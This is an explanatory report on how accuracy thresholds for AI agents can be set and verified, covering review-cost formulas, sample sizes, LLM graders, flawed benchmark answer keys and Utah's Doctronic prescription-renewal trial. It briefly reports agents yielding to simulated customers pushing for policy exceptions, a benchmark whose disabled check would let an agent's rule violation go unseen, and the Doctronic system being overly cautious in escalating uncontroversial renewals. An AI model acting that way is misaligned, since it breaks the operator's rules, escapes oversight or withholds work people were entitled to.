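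Targets in litigation can be much lower. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012), a Virginia court let the defendants use software with a target of finding 75 percent of the relevant documents. The defendants argued that lawyers reading the documents would find only about 60 percent, at far greater cost. Unlike the coding thresholds, this target came with a justification based on cost and human performance.

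### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers usually limit how often a dangerous failure may happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours has a published derivation. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided the allowance equally among them, which leaves one per billion hours for each. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but anyone who disagrees can change it and recalculate the target.

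An accuracy threshold doesn't limit how many errors an agent makes per hour or how severe they are. An agent that takes one action a minute with 95 percent accuracy averages three errors an hour. Most of them may be harmless, so engineers classify failures by their consequences before setting a permitted rate.

Some safety limits are closer in form to an accuracy threshold. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, the strictest level of the international standard, SIL 4, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. The equipment must therefore work more than 99.99 percent of the times it is needed. Rabanser and colleagues' table gives one failure in 100,000, which is the lower end of the SIL 4 range.

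### Deriving a threshold from costs

A firm can calculate when a review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an output is right, r the reviewer's catch rate, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. A review prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, so it pays when

(1 − p) × r × E > R.

Solving for p gives the cut-off below which the firm should review an output:

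p < 1 − R / (r × E).

If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and a review costs $5, the cut-off is 98.3 percent for a $500 error and 83.3 percent for a $50 error. A cut-off of 95 percent is right only if an error costs about $167, or 33 times as much as a review. If an error costs less than $8.33, a review costs more than it saves on average, even when the output is certain to be wrong.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 invented outputs, 100 of which were wrong.

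| Confidence score | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 150 | 65 | $19 |
| 80 to 90 | 100 | 15 | $56 |
| 90 to 95 | 150 | 10 | $125 |
| 95 to 99 | 200 | 6 | $278 |
| 99 or higher | 400 | 4 | $833 |

If each error costs $50, the firm should review only the outputs that score below 80. That leaves 61 wrong outputs (35 that nobody reviewed and 26 that reviewers missed), so the final accuracy is 93.9 percent. If each error costs $500, the firm should review everything that scores below 99, which leaves about 42 wrong outputs and an accuracy of 95.8 percent.

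Review can't raise accuracy above 96 percent in this example, because reviewers who checked all 1,000 outputs would still miss 40 errors. A client who needs 99 percent accuracy therefore needs a better agent or better reviewers, and raising the confidence threshold won't help.

The formula needs a probability for each output, so the confidence scores have to be calibrated. A firm that knows only its agent's average accuracy can still compare that average with the cut-off, but only to decide whether to review every output or none.

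A cut-off can be low because reviewers miss most errors, even if outputs are unsafe without review. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 10 percent, as it might when errors are rare, the cut-off for a $500 error drops from 98.3 to 90 percent, because reviews of outputs between those levels now prevent too few errors to be worth $5 each. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they catch 60 percent of errors but turn 1 percent of correct outputs into $500 errors, the cut-off is 96.7 percent.

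### Rare, permanent and other people's losses

A few very expensive errors can account for most of the average cost. If 99 errors in 100 cost $50 and the other one costs $100,000, the average is about $1,050, and the cut-off rises from 83.3 to 99.2 percent. The firm would do better to identify which outputs could contain the $100,000 error and review those than to review almost everything.

NHS payment audits show that an error rate can differ widely from the net financial effect of the errors. In the Audit Commission's figures for 2012–13, the average rate of errors that affected the price ranged from 8.0 to 16.4 percent across three groups, while the net financial error ranged from −1.4 to 2.9 percent. Overcharges and undercharges can cancel out in the net figure. This is useful for a health service calculating its total bill, but errors in different patients' records do not offset each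 other.

Combining risks into a single score requires weighing frequent small harms against rare large ones. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, scoring severity as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 4 percent of its tasks therefore gets the same risk score as one with high-severity violations in 1 percent. Few firms would consider the two agents equally safe if the high-severity violation were deleting a customer's database.

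An error costs less if someone can still correct it. Suppose the firm later finds 80 percent of its $500 errors before a client relies on them, and each correction costs $10. The average error then costs $108, and the cut-off falls from 98.3 to 92.3 percent. Finding a mistaken payment doesn't reduce its cost if the firm can't recover the money, so the firm should use a higher cut-off for such payments than for drafts.

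The formula also works only if losses average out over many outputs. A firm can absorb a thousand $500 errors over a few years, but after an error that bankrupts it, there are no later gains to offset the loss. For actions that could ruin the firm or kill someone, it makes more sense to set a maximum failure rate, as in aviation, or to forbid the agent to act alone.

Another problem is that a firm may set the threshold too low when other people bear the cost of its errors. Suppose a wrong report costs the firm $50 and its client $450. A firm that counts only its own loss will stop reviewing at 83.3 percent, but counting both losses raises the threshold to 98.3 percent. The firm may even profit from an error, as a hospital does when it bills for a more expensive treatment than the patient received. The people who bear the losses therefore have a reason to set the threshold themselves or make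 the firm liable.

### At least as accurate as a person

Another possible standard is that an agent should be at least as accurate as the people who now do the work, who also make errors. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain* reports that the NHS coding error rate fell from 16 to 11 percent after audits began in 2007. A 95 percent accuracy threshold would then have ruled out an AI system with a 7 percent error rate, even though the system would have made over a third fewer errors than people did.

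The cost calculation suggests how strictly to apply this standard. If people have accuracy h and using the agent saves S dollars per output, then an agent with accuracy p is worth using when

(h − p) × E < S.

If the agent saves $10 per task, it can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than people and still break even when an error costs $50. That margin falls to 2 points when an error costs $500, and to 0.1 points at $10,000. The calculation assumes that the same party gets the savings and bears the losses, but often the firm keeps the savings while its clients bear the losses.

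It is also unclear which people the agent has to match. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether a system should be compared with an average person or the best one, and whether it has to do better on every measure or only on one. They also argue that the answer depends on the system's role. A program that replaces dermatologists' skin checks should be more accurate than dermatologists, but a less accurate one may be enough to support family doctors or to decide which patients a specialist sees first. People's limited ability to contest an AI system's decisions could justify a higher standard. For an entirely new task, there may be no human record to compare with.

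Comparing overall accuracy can also be misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app whose makers claimed 99.8 percent accuracy in detecting skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the general population while missing every case. A fair comparison has to count missed cancers and false alarms separately.

Reported human error rates depend on what counts as an error and who reports it. In *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003), about 87 percent of the managers surveyed said that fewer than 5 percent of their institution's records contained coding errors serious enough to change the patient's payment group. The NHS audits checked random samples of records and found higher error rates, but differences between the two countries and in what counted as an error may explain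 part of the gap.

Disagreement between experts also limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy. If two qualified reviewers agree on 85 percent of cases, the level that HHS initially accepted, a system as good as the first reviewer could score only 85 percent when the second reviewer marks its work. A 95 percent threshold would require the system to agree with the second reviewer more often than the first reviewer does.

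Finally, an agent that matches human accuracy can still pose a greater risk. Human coders make different mistakes, but copies of one agent are likely to repeat the same ones, so a single flaw can affect every customer at once. The agent may also do far more work because it is cheap, so total errors can rise even if the error rate falls.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how developers measured it, and the system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the level could rise as technology improves.

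The European Commission's *AI Act* lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. An agent that writes reports on manufacturers would probably not count as high-risk.

"Accuracy" has a broader meaning in the law than in statistics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that in the Commission's request for technical standards, the term means the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Developers must list and justify the accuracy measures they use, and report the expected accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. The group figures make it harder to hide poor results for a small group behind a good average.

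Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a uniform threshold couldn't work across such different uses, because choosing one means deciding how much harm is tolerable. They also see a risk that developers who are free to set their own thresholds will choose poorly. They expect the technical standards to focus on procedures and leave the hardest decisions to developers and regulators. With a calculation based on costs, a regulator could at least see which assumptions produced the threshold.

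The accuracy requirement does not apply yet. According to Cooley (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out, and the one on accuracy was still in development.

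Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on practices such as social scoring, rules for developers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, most of the remaining provisions. None of these sets a minimum accuracy.

In the United States, medical devices that use AI must meet legal standards of safety and effectiveness, but there is no general accuracy threshold. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test their devices on data representative of the intended patients, and report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer has shown that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale.

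## How can a deployed system be shown to meet its threshold?

A firm usually has to show that its agent meets the threshold by checking only some of the agent's work. A short run of correct reports proves little, because an agent that is right only 90 percent of the time will still produce 20 correct reports in a row about one time in eight.

### How many cases a test needs

If an agent's true accuracy is exactly 95 percent and its errors are independent, the chance of 59 correct reports in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. At any lower accuracy, the chance is smaller. So if 59 checked reports contain no errors, the firm can claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent is at least 95 percent accurate. The table gives the number of cases needed for higher thresholds and for tests that find one or two errors. The firm has to choose the number of cases before it starts checking.

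| Errors found | To support 95% accuracy | To support 99% | To support 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is below about 3/n. A firm that issues 100 reports a month would need 3,000 reports without an error, or two and a half years of work, to support a claim of 99.9 percent accuracy.

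The smallest test, which allows no errors in 59 reports, also fails a 99 percent accurate agent 45 percent of the time. The firm needs roughly 630 reports to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a 97 percent accurate agent exceeds 95 percent.

In the earlier example, 190 correct reports out of 200 gave an interval of about 91 to 97 percent, which doesn't establish an accuracy of 95 percent. At least 196 of the 200 would have to be correct to establish that.

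The textbook formula for such intervals assumes that the measured accuracy varies around the true value in a bell curve. For 190 out of 200 it gives 92 to 98 percent, which is slightly too favourable, and for a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's "95 percent" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which produced the 91 to 97 percent above, or a simple Bayesian one. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is a little wider than necessary.

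These calculations apply only to the kind of case the firm sampled. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the broader population of similar questions. Firms usually care about generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate.

Even a broader estimate can miss what real customers do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a simulated airline customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar overall scores. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would learn little from those scores.

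### Repeated looks and repeated customers

Suppose the firm tests a fresh batch of 59 reports every month and announces success the first time a batch contains no errors. An agent that is exactly 95 percent accurate has a 4.8 percent chance of passing any one batch, but a 45 percent chance of passing at least once in a year. The same problem arises if the firm checks its results every day and stops when they look good.

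A sequential test lets the firm check the results after every report. One version compares the hypothesis that the agent is 99 percent accurate with the hypothesis that it is 95 percent accurate. The score starts at 1. Each correct report multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The firm declares success if the score reaches 20. An agent that is at most 95 percent accurate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching that score, however long the test runs. But the test takes longer, because an agent needs 73 correct reports in a row instead of 59, and each error raises that number by about 39.

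Many cases from one customer weaken the evidence in a different way, because their errors tend to go together. If one client's filings have an unusual layout, the agent may misread all of them. When each client supplies m reports, and the correlation between the errors in two reports from the same client is ρ, the sample is worth only

number of reports / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 200 reports from 20 clients and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 71, and the interval for 95 percent measured accuracy widens to roughly 87 to 98 percent.

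Clustered standard errors estimate this kind of correction from the data. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting intervals are still unreliable in small samples, and suggest a Bayesian model of the differences between groups instead. Neither method can help a firm whose 200 reports all come from one client, because those reports give no evidence about its other clients.

Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. Rabanser and colleagues ran each airline task five times, but they still covered only 26 tasks. A perfect score on all 26 would have shown with 95 percent confidence that an agent's accuracy was at least 89 percent.

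### Auditing what nobody reviewed

When a pipeline escalates its doubtful cases to human reviewers, they see an unrepresentative sample of its output. Suppose that of 10,000 reports, 2,000 go to a reviewer and 8,000 pass automatically. If reviewers find 360 errors in the 2,000, the firm still doesn't know how many errors are in the other 8,000, which include all of the agent's most confident mistakes.

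To measure that group's error rate, the firm can draw 300 of the 8,000 reports at random and check each one against the filings. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 60 to 340 errors among all 8,000. The audit therefore supports an accuracy threshold of 95 percent for the reports that pass automatically, but not 98 or 99 percent.

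This holds only if the auditors find every error in the reports they check. If they catch 60 percent, like the reviewers in earlier examples, the sample probably contains about ten errors, not just the six they found. The estimate rises to 3.3 percent and the upper end of the interval to 7.2 percent, so the audit no longer shows that the system meets the threshold. Planted errors can be used to measure the share of errors that auditors catch, as they are for reviewers.

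The reviewed cases need an audit as well. If the agent got 600 of the 2,000 escalated reports wrong and reviewers corrected 360 of them, 240 errors remain, more than the estimated 160 among the reports that passed automatically. The total is 400 errors in 10,000 reports, a residual error rate of 4 percent.

A firm can check the cases where errors would cost the most more often than others, as long as it weights the results. For instance, 400 of the 8,000 reports might support very large investments. The firm audits 150 of those and finds six errors, then audits 150 of the other 7,600 and finds two. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 2.7 percent, while weighting each group by its share of all reports gives 1.5 percent. The audit also shows an error rate of about 4 percent among the reports that support very large investments.

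The first agent steps to check are those that change something, such as a cancellation or a refund. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14 to 18 percent of the steps in a customer service test made such changes. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut an agent's odds of success by 87 to 96 percent, compared with 4 to 19 percent for a step that only looked something up. The gap is this large partly because the test grades agents mainly on the final state of the database.

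### When the answer key is wrong

An audit compares the agent's output with a reference, such as an expert's judgement or an answer key, and the reference can be wrong. Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out, because two people who read the same outdated filing will agree on its outdated figure.

Suppose an agent is 97 percent accurate, but 5 percent of the answers in the answer key are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the agent will score about 92 percent (0.97 × 0.95). A perfect agent would score 95 percent. In 1,000 cases, the agent would seem to make about 78 errors, but in about 49 of those the agent would be right and the key wrong.

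Errors in the answer key can also inflate an agent's score. If an expert prepared the key by lightly editing the same model's output, the key may contain the agent's mistakes. The agent could then score 98 percent despite those mistakes, and rechecking only the cases where the agent and the key disagree would not reveal them. Someone also has to recheck a sample of the cases where the two agree.

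Real answer keys can be much worse than this. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test. One key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation. Others accepted only one order of steps when several were valid. The instructions for 31 tasks also lacked detail, for example by telling the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. The table shows how three models did before and after the researchers corrected the keys and clarified the instructions.

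| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. With 50 tasks, the small differences on the original set could have been due to chance, and a buyer who relied on them would have picked the wrong model.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately and found flaws in 25. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies that agents passed a flawed task on all five attempts only 1.6 percent of the time. Some of that rise may come from how the researchers searched for flaws, because they started with tasks that nearly every agent had failed.

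The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, and 29 tasks appear on at least one of their lists of flawed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditors, which flagged 35 and 33 tasks respectively. So there is no undisputed list of which reference answers are wrong.

The simulated environment can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool that returns a success message without saving anything in MedAgentBench, a test with medical records. In a later version of τ-bench, the code that should stop an agent from adding data to an inactive phone line is switched off. An agent that broke this rule would get no error message, and a grader who looked only at the result could miss the violation.

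### Models as graders

Human audits are slow, so many firms have a language model grade the outputs. If a is the agent's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts and u the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × u.

A judge that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones.

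| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 98% | 93.7% |

With this judge, an agent that is 98 percent accurate would fail a 95 percent threshold no matter how many cases the firm graded, because more grades would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

If the firm knows the judge's error rates from cases that people have also graded, it can reverse the formula:

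true accuracy = (measured accuracy − u) / (s − u).

Errors in the estimates of s and u carry over into the result, which becomes unstable when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. Here s − u is 0.65, so an error of one point in the measured accuracy becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the result.

The judge's error rates also depend on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The difference s − u was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is hardly better than chance. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true difference. A firm that replaces its agent therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again.

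Many researchers report that their LLM judge agrees closely with people, then treat its scores as human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no grades, closer agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it. A judge can agree with people on nearly every case and still slightly favour longer answers, and in a large sample that preference looks like a real difference.

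A judge's accuracy also depends on the question. Judges came close to human annotators when they checked a report against one specific requirement. But in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right in only 68 percent of cases when it predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. No judge could have scored 100 percent on this task, because people's preferences differ.

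### A few human grades and many model grades

Human grades alone leave a wide interval because there are few of them, while model grades alone are biased, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. A judge grades every case, people grade a random sample, and the firm calculates

error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all cases − judge's rate in the sample).

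In the audit, people found errors in 2 percent of the 300 sampled reports. If the judge flags 3 percent of that sample but 4 percent of all 8,000 reports, the sample was apparently a little easier than the rest. The difference of 1 percentage point is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the 2 percent, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 3 percent. The weight is between 0 and 1, and is smaller for a less informative judge. Even if the judge flags far too many reports or far too few, its bias affects both of its rates and cancels out on average.

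The correction's main assumption is that the firm chose the sample at random. If people grade only escalated cases, or the ones easiest to check, the correction can be wrong. It also needs enough human grades. Arawjo's software requires at least 15, but even that is far too few when errors are rare, because a sample of 15 will often contain no errors.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. With n human grades and N cases in all, the combined estimate is about as precise as

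n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

human grades alone. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it adds about half as many grades again, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

Rare errors make that hard to achieve. The earlier verifier flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong, ρ² is 0.31, and 300 human grades combined with the verifier's are as informative as about 430 human grades would be alone. If only 2 percent are wrong, most flags are false alarms, ρ² falls to 0.10, and the equivalent is about 330. At that error rate, a firm would gain more from 50 extra human grades than from 8,000 by this verifier.

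### When the agent or its work changes

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. Afterwards, the provider may update the model, the firm may change an instruction or a tool, and clients may start asking about banks instead of manufacturers.

Official guidance on monitoring is still general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, calls best practices "nascent". It lists detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs, among the unsolved problems. Its open questions include how often to monitor and how much of the monitoring to automate. It also notes that companies share little information about incidents, which makes it hard for a firm to learn from others how quickly agents get worse. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a framework for assessing the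 real-world outcomes of AI systems, including agents. Organisations are meant to adapt it to their own uses.

A new model version, new instructions or tools, or a new type of client or document should trigger a new test at once. Other changes show up indirectly, such as through a jump in escalations, flags or complaints. These signs are easy to track, but if an agent starts making errors and stays confident, complaints will be the only sign. Only continued random audits would reveal the errors sooner.

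A firm can test a new version with less work by running it on cases that the old version has already handled. Suppose the two versions give the same answer in 940 of 1,000 cases. People need to check only the other 60 to find the difference in accuracy. If the new version alone is right in 35 of them and the old one alone in 15, the new version is 2 percentage points more accurate on the 1,000 cases. This comparison misses cases where both versions give the same wrong answer, so the firm still needs an audit to measure the new version's overall accuracy.

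Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of reliability before an agent moves from a trial to regular use, and that they repeat the tests over time. The firm also needs a rule for moving the agent back, and it should write the rule before it sees the results. With 300 randomly audited reports a month and a threshold of 95 percent, the rule could look like this:

| Errors in 300 reports | What the audit supports | Response |
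|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Accuracy is at least 95% | Reports continue to pass automatically |
| 9 to 21 | Neither conclusion | People review more reports while the firm enlarges the audit |
| 22 or more | Accuracy is below 95% | People review every report |

The middle row covers a wide range of error counts, and a firm's response to it depends on whether the firm requires evidence that the agent is bad or evidence that it is good. A firm that withdraws autonomy only after 22 errors is waiting for proof that the agent is bad, and by then more than 7 percent of the audited reports are wrong. A firm that reacts at nine errors requires continued evidence that the agent is good, but it will get false alarms, because an agent with a steady error rate of 2 percent will make nine or more errors in about one month in seven. That is a good reason to respond with a larger audit instead of switching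 the agent off. If the error rate rose to 6 percent, the firm would almost certainly notice within a month. With only 30 audited reports a month, it would expect about two errors instead of fewer than one, and could easily mistake the increase for chance.

Severe errors need a separate rule because they are too rare for their rate to be estimated reliably. One payment to the wrong account may be enough reason to stop all automatic payments until someone has found the cause. The agent should have to pass a test on new cases before automatic payments resume, because a fix that works on the reports that exposed the problem may not work on others.

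## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

Utah is testing whether an AI system can take over prescription renewals for patients with chronic conditions, a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. The state plans to loosen human review in stages. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) dates the launch of the system, made by the New York start-up Doctronic, to December 2025. Utah could allow it because the state has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which officials temporarily waive certain rules so that a company can try out a technology.

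### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms that the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with records of dispensed prescriptions in the Surescripts network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

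The system must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs the patient $4 and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit.

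The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and excludes controlled substances. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That description is also hard to reconcile with the memo's proposal that patients on certain blood thinners should have current laboratory values on file before a refill. The state has since removed several drugs over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

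### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement names measures that Doctronic must report in each phase. In phase one, these are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. None of them has a target value. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) gave "consistent safety" as the condition for leaving phase one but set no numerical threshold for it.

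The state could have set separate limits for serious and minor errors in advance. A single agreement rate may be a poor test, since one dangerous renewal matters more than ten disputes over whether to supply 30 or 90 days. But without any limit, an outsider can't tell which results would have stopped the trial from moving on.

Published accounts also differ on how to count the first 250. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts patients, while Medical Economics reported in January that physicians must review 250 decisions in each drug class. The original rule counted patients, since the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients and never to 250 per class. But the agreement lets the head of the AI office amend the plan in writing, so a stricter rule could have replaced the original one.

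The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would come to 2,250. At the rate of renewals through September, completing them would take almost three years, even if patients were spread evenly across the classes.

### What 250 reviews can establish

The table assumes one renewal per patient, independent errors and reviewers who catch every error.

| Renewals reviewed | If there are no errors, the error rate is probably below | Chance of missing a problem that affects 1 renewal in 1,000 |
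|---|---|---|
| 28 (an average class in phase one) | 10% | 97% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |

"Probably" means with 95 percent confidence. If no more than six of 250 reviewed renewals are wrong, that is enough to show that the system is at least 95 percent accurate. Even no errors in 250 reviews would not quite establish 99 percent accuracy.

They establish much less about individual drugs, because 250 patients across 192 drugs is an average of little more than one patient per drug. Only five of the drugs are in the class that includes blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding, and phase one could end after very few patients taking drugs in that class.

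Phase three would add evidence slowly. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average through September. At that volume, reviewers checking 5 to 10 percent of renewals would see at most seven a month. If 2 percent of renewals were wrong, they would expect to find about one error a year.

### The results so far

| Result | Out of | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% of treatment plans matched a clinician's | 500 urgent-care visits before the trial | Doctronic's own study |
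| 72% recommended for renewal | Cases in the first five months | The AI |
| 91% agreement | Those recommended renewals | Doctronic's physicians |
| 97% agreement | No stated total | Doctronic's public statements |
| Fewer than 600 completed by the AI | 2,317 requests, January to September | Doctronic's data |
| 13 renewals flagged for safety | No stated total | Two physicians who both disagreed with the AI |

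The 99.2 percent figure comes from a study that compared the AI with clinicians on urgent-care visits, which require diagnosing a patient and choosing a treatment. Renewing a prescription is a different task because it requires judging whether a treatment that someone chose earlier is still right. The study's standard for a match also seems to have been fairly loose. The AI's main diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19 percent of cases, or 95 visits, but at most four visits had plans that didn't match. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data still convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state.

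The first results from actual renewals were less favourable. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, but warns that the sample was small. If the sample was 250 cases, the AI recommended 180 renewals and physicians disagreed with about 16 of them, and the 95 percent confidence interval for agreement would be 86 to 94 percent.

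Doctronic's figure of 97 percent must come from a different period or a different definition of agreement, because the overall agreement rate in this data was at most about 94 percent. Of every 100 cases, the AI recommended 72 for renewal, and physicians agreed with about 66 of those. Even if they had agreed with all 28 of its other decisions, the total would be about 94.

Neither figure is an accuracy rate. Doctronic employs or contracts the reviewers, and automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with the AI. The results also don't compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. If physicians would also dispute 9 percent of their colleagues' renewals, the AI's result would look normal.

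How much a 9 percent disagreement rate matters depends on how harmful the disputed renewals are. If the rate held in phase two, about 90 of every 1,000 renewals would reach a pharmacy before a physician objected. If the physicians are always right, requiring their approval in advance is worth the cost only if the average disputed renewal does more than 11 times as much harm as a review costs. After about three months, the state reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disputed cases carried between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk".

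The data through September come from Doctronic's reports to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the reports, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The data imply that the AI completed at most 26 percent of requests, whereas it had earlier recommended renewing 72 percent.

The two rates may have different denominators. If the AI still approved 72 percent of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would mean about 830 assessments. The other 1,500 or so requests could have ended earlier, for example because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. Escalation may also explain part of the gap. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told reporters in July that the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial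 decisions to doctors.

We can't calculate an error rate from the 13 flagged renewals without knowing how many renewals physicians reviewed. The rate would be 2.2 percent if they reviewed 600 and 6.5 percent if they reviewed 200. A renewal was flagged only if both physicians disagreed with the AI. This makes it less likely that a flag reflects only a difference in preference, but it leaves out any renewal that only one physician considered unsafe.

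Doctronic also reports no adverse events. The agreement requires the company to report the harms it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a bleed weeks later may not connect it with the renewal or tell Doctronic. Even if every harmed patient had come forward, finding no harm in 600 renewals would only show that harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200.

### Errors that no reviewer can see

Suppose a patient takes 50 micrograms of levothyroxine. If the system records 150 micrograms, that is a hallucination. If it correctly records that she has developed palpitations, a possible sign of too high a dose, and renews the drug anyway, that is an error of clinical judgement. The system may also record everything she says correctly, follow the guidelines and still renew the wrong dose, because she didn't mention a recent blood test showing that her dose was too high.

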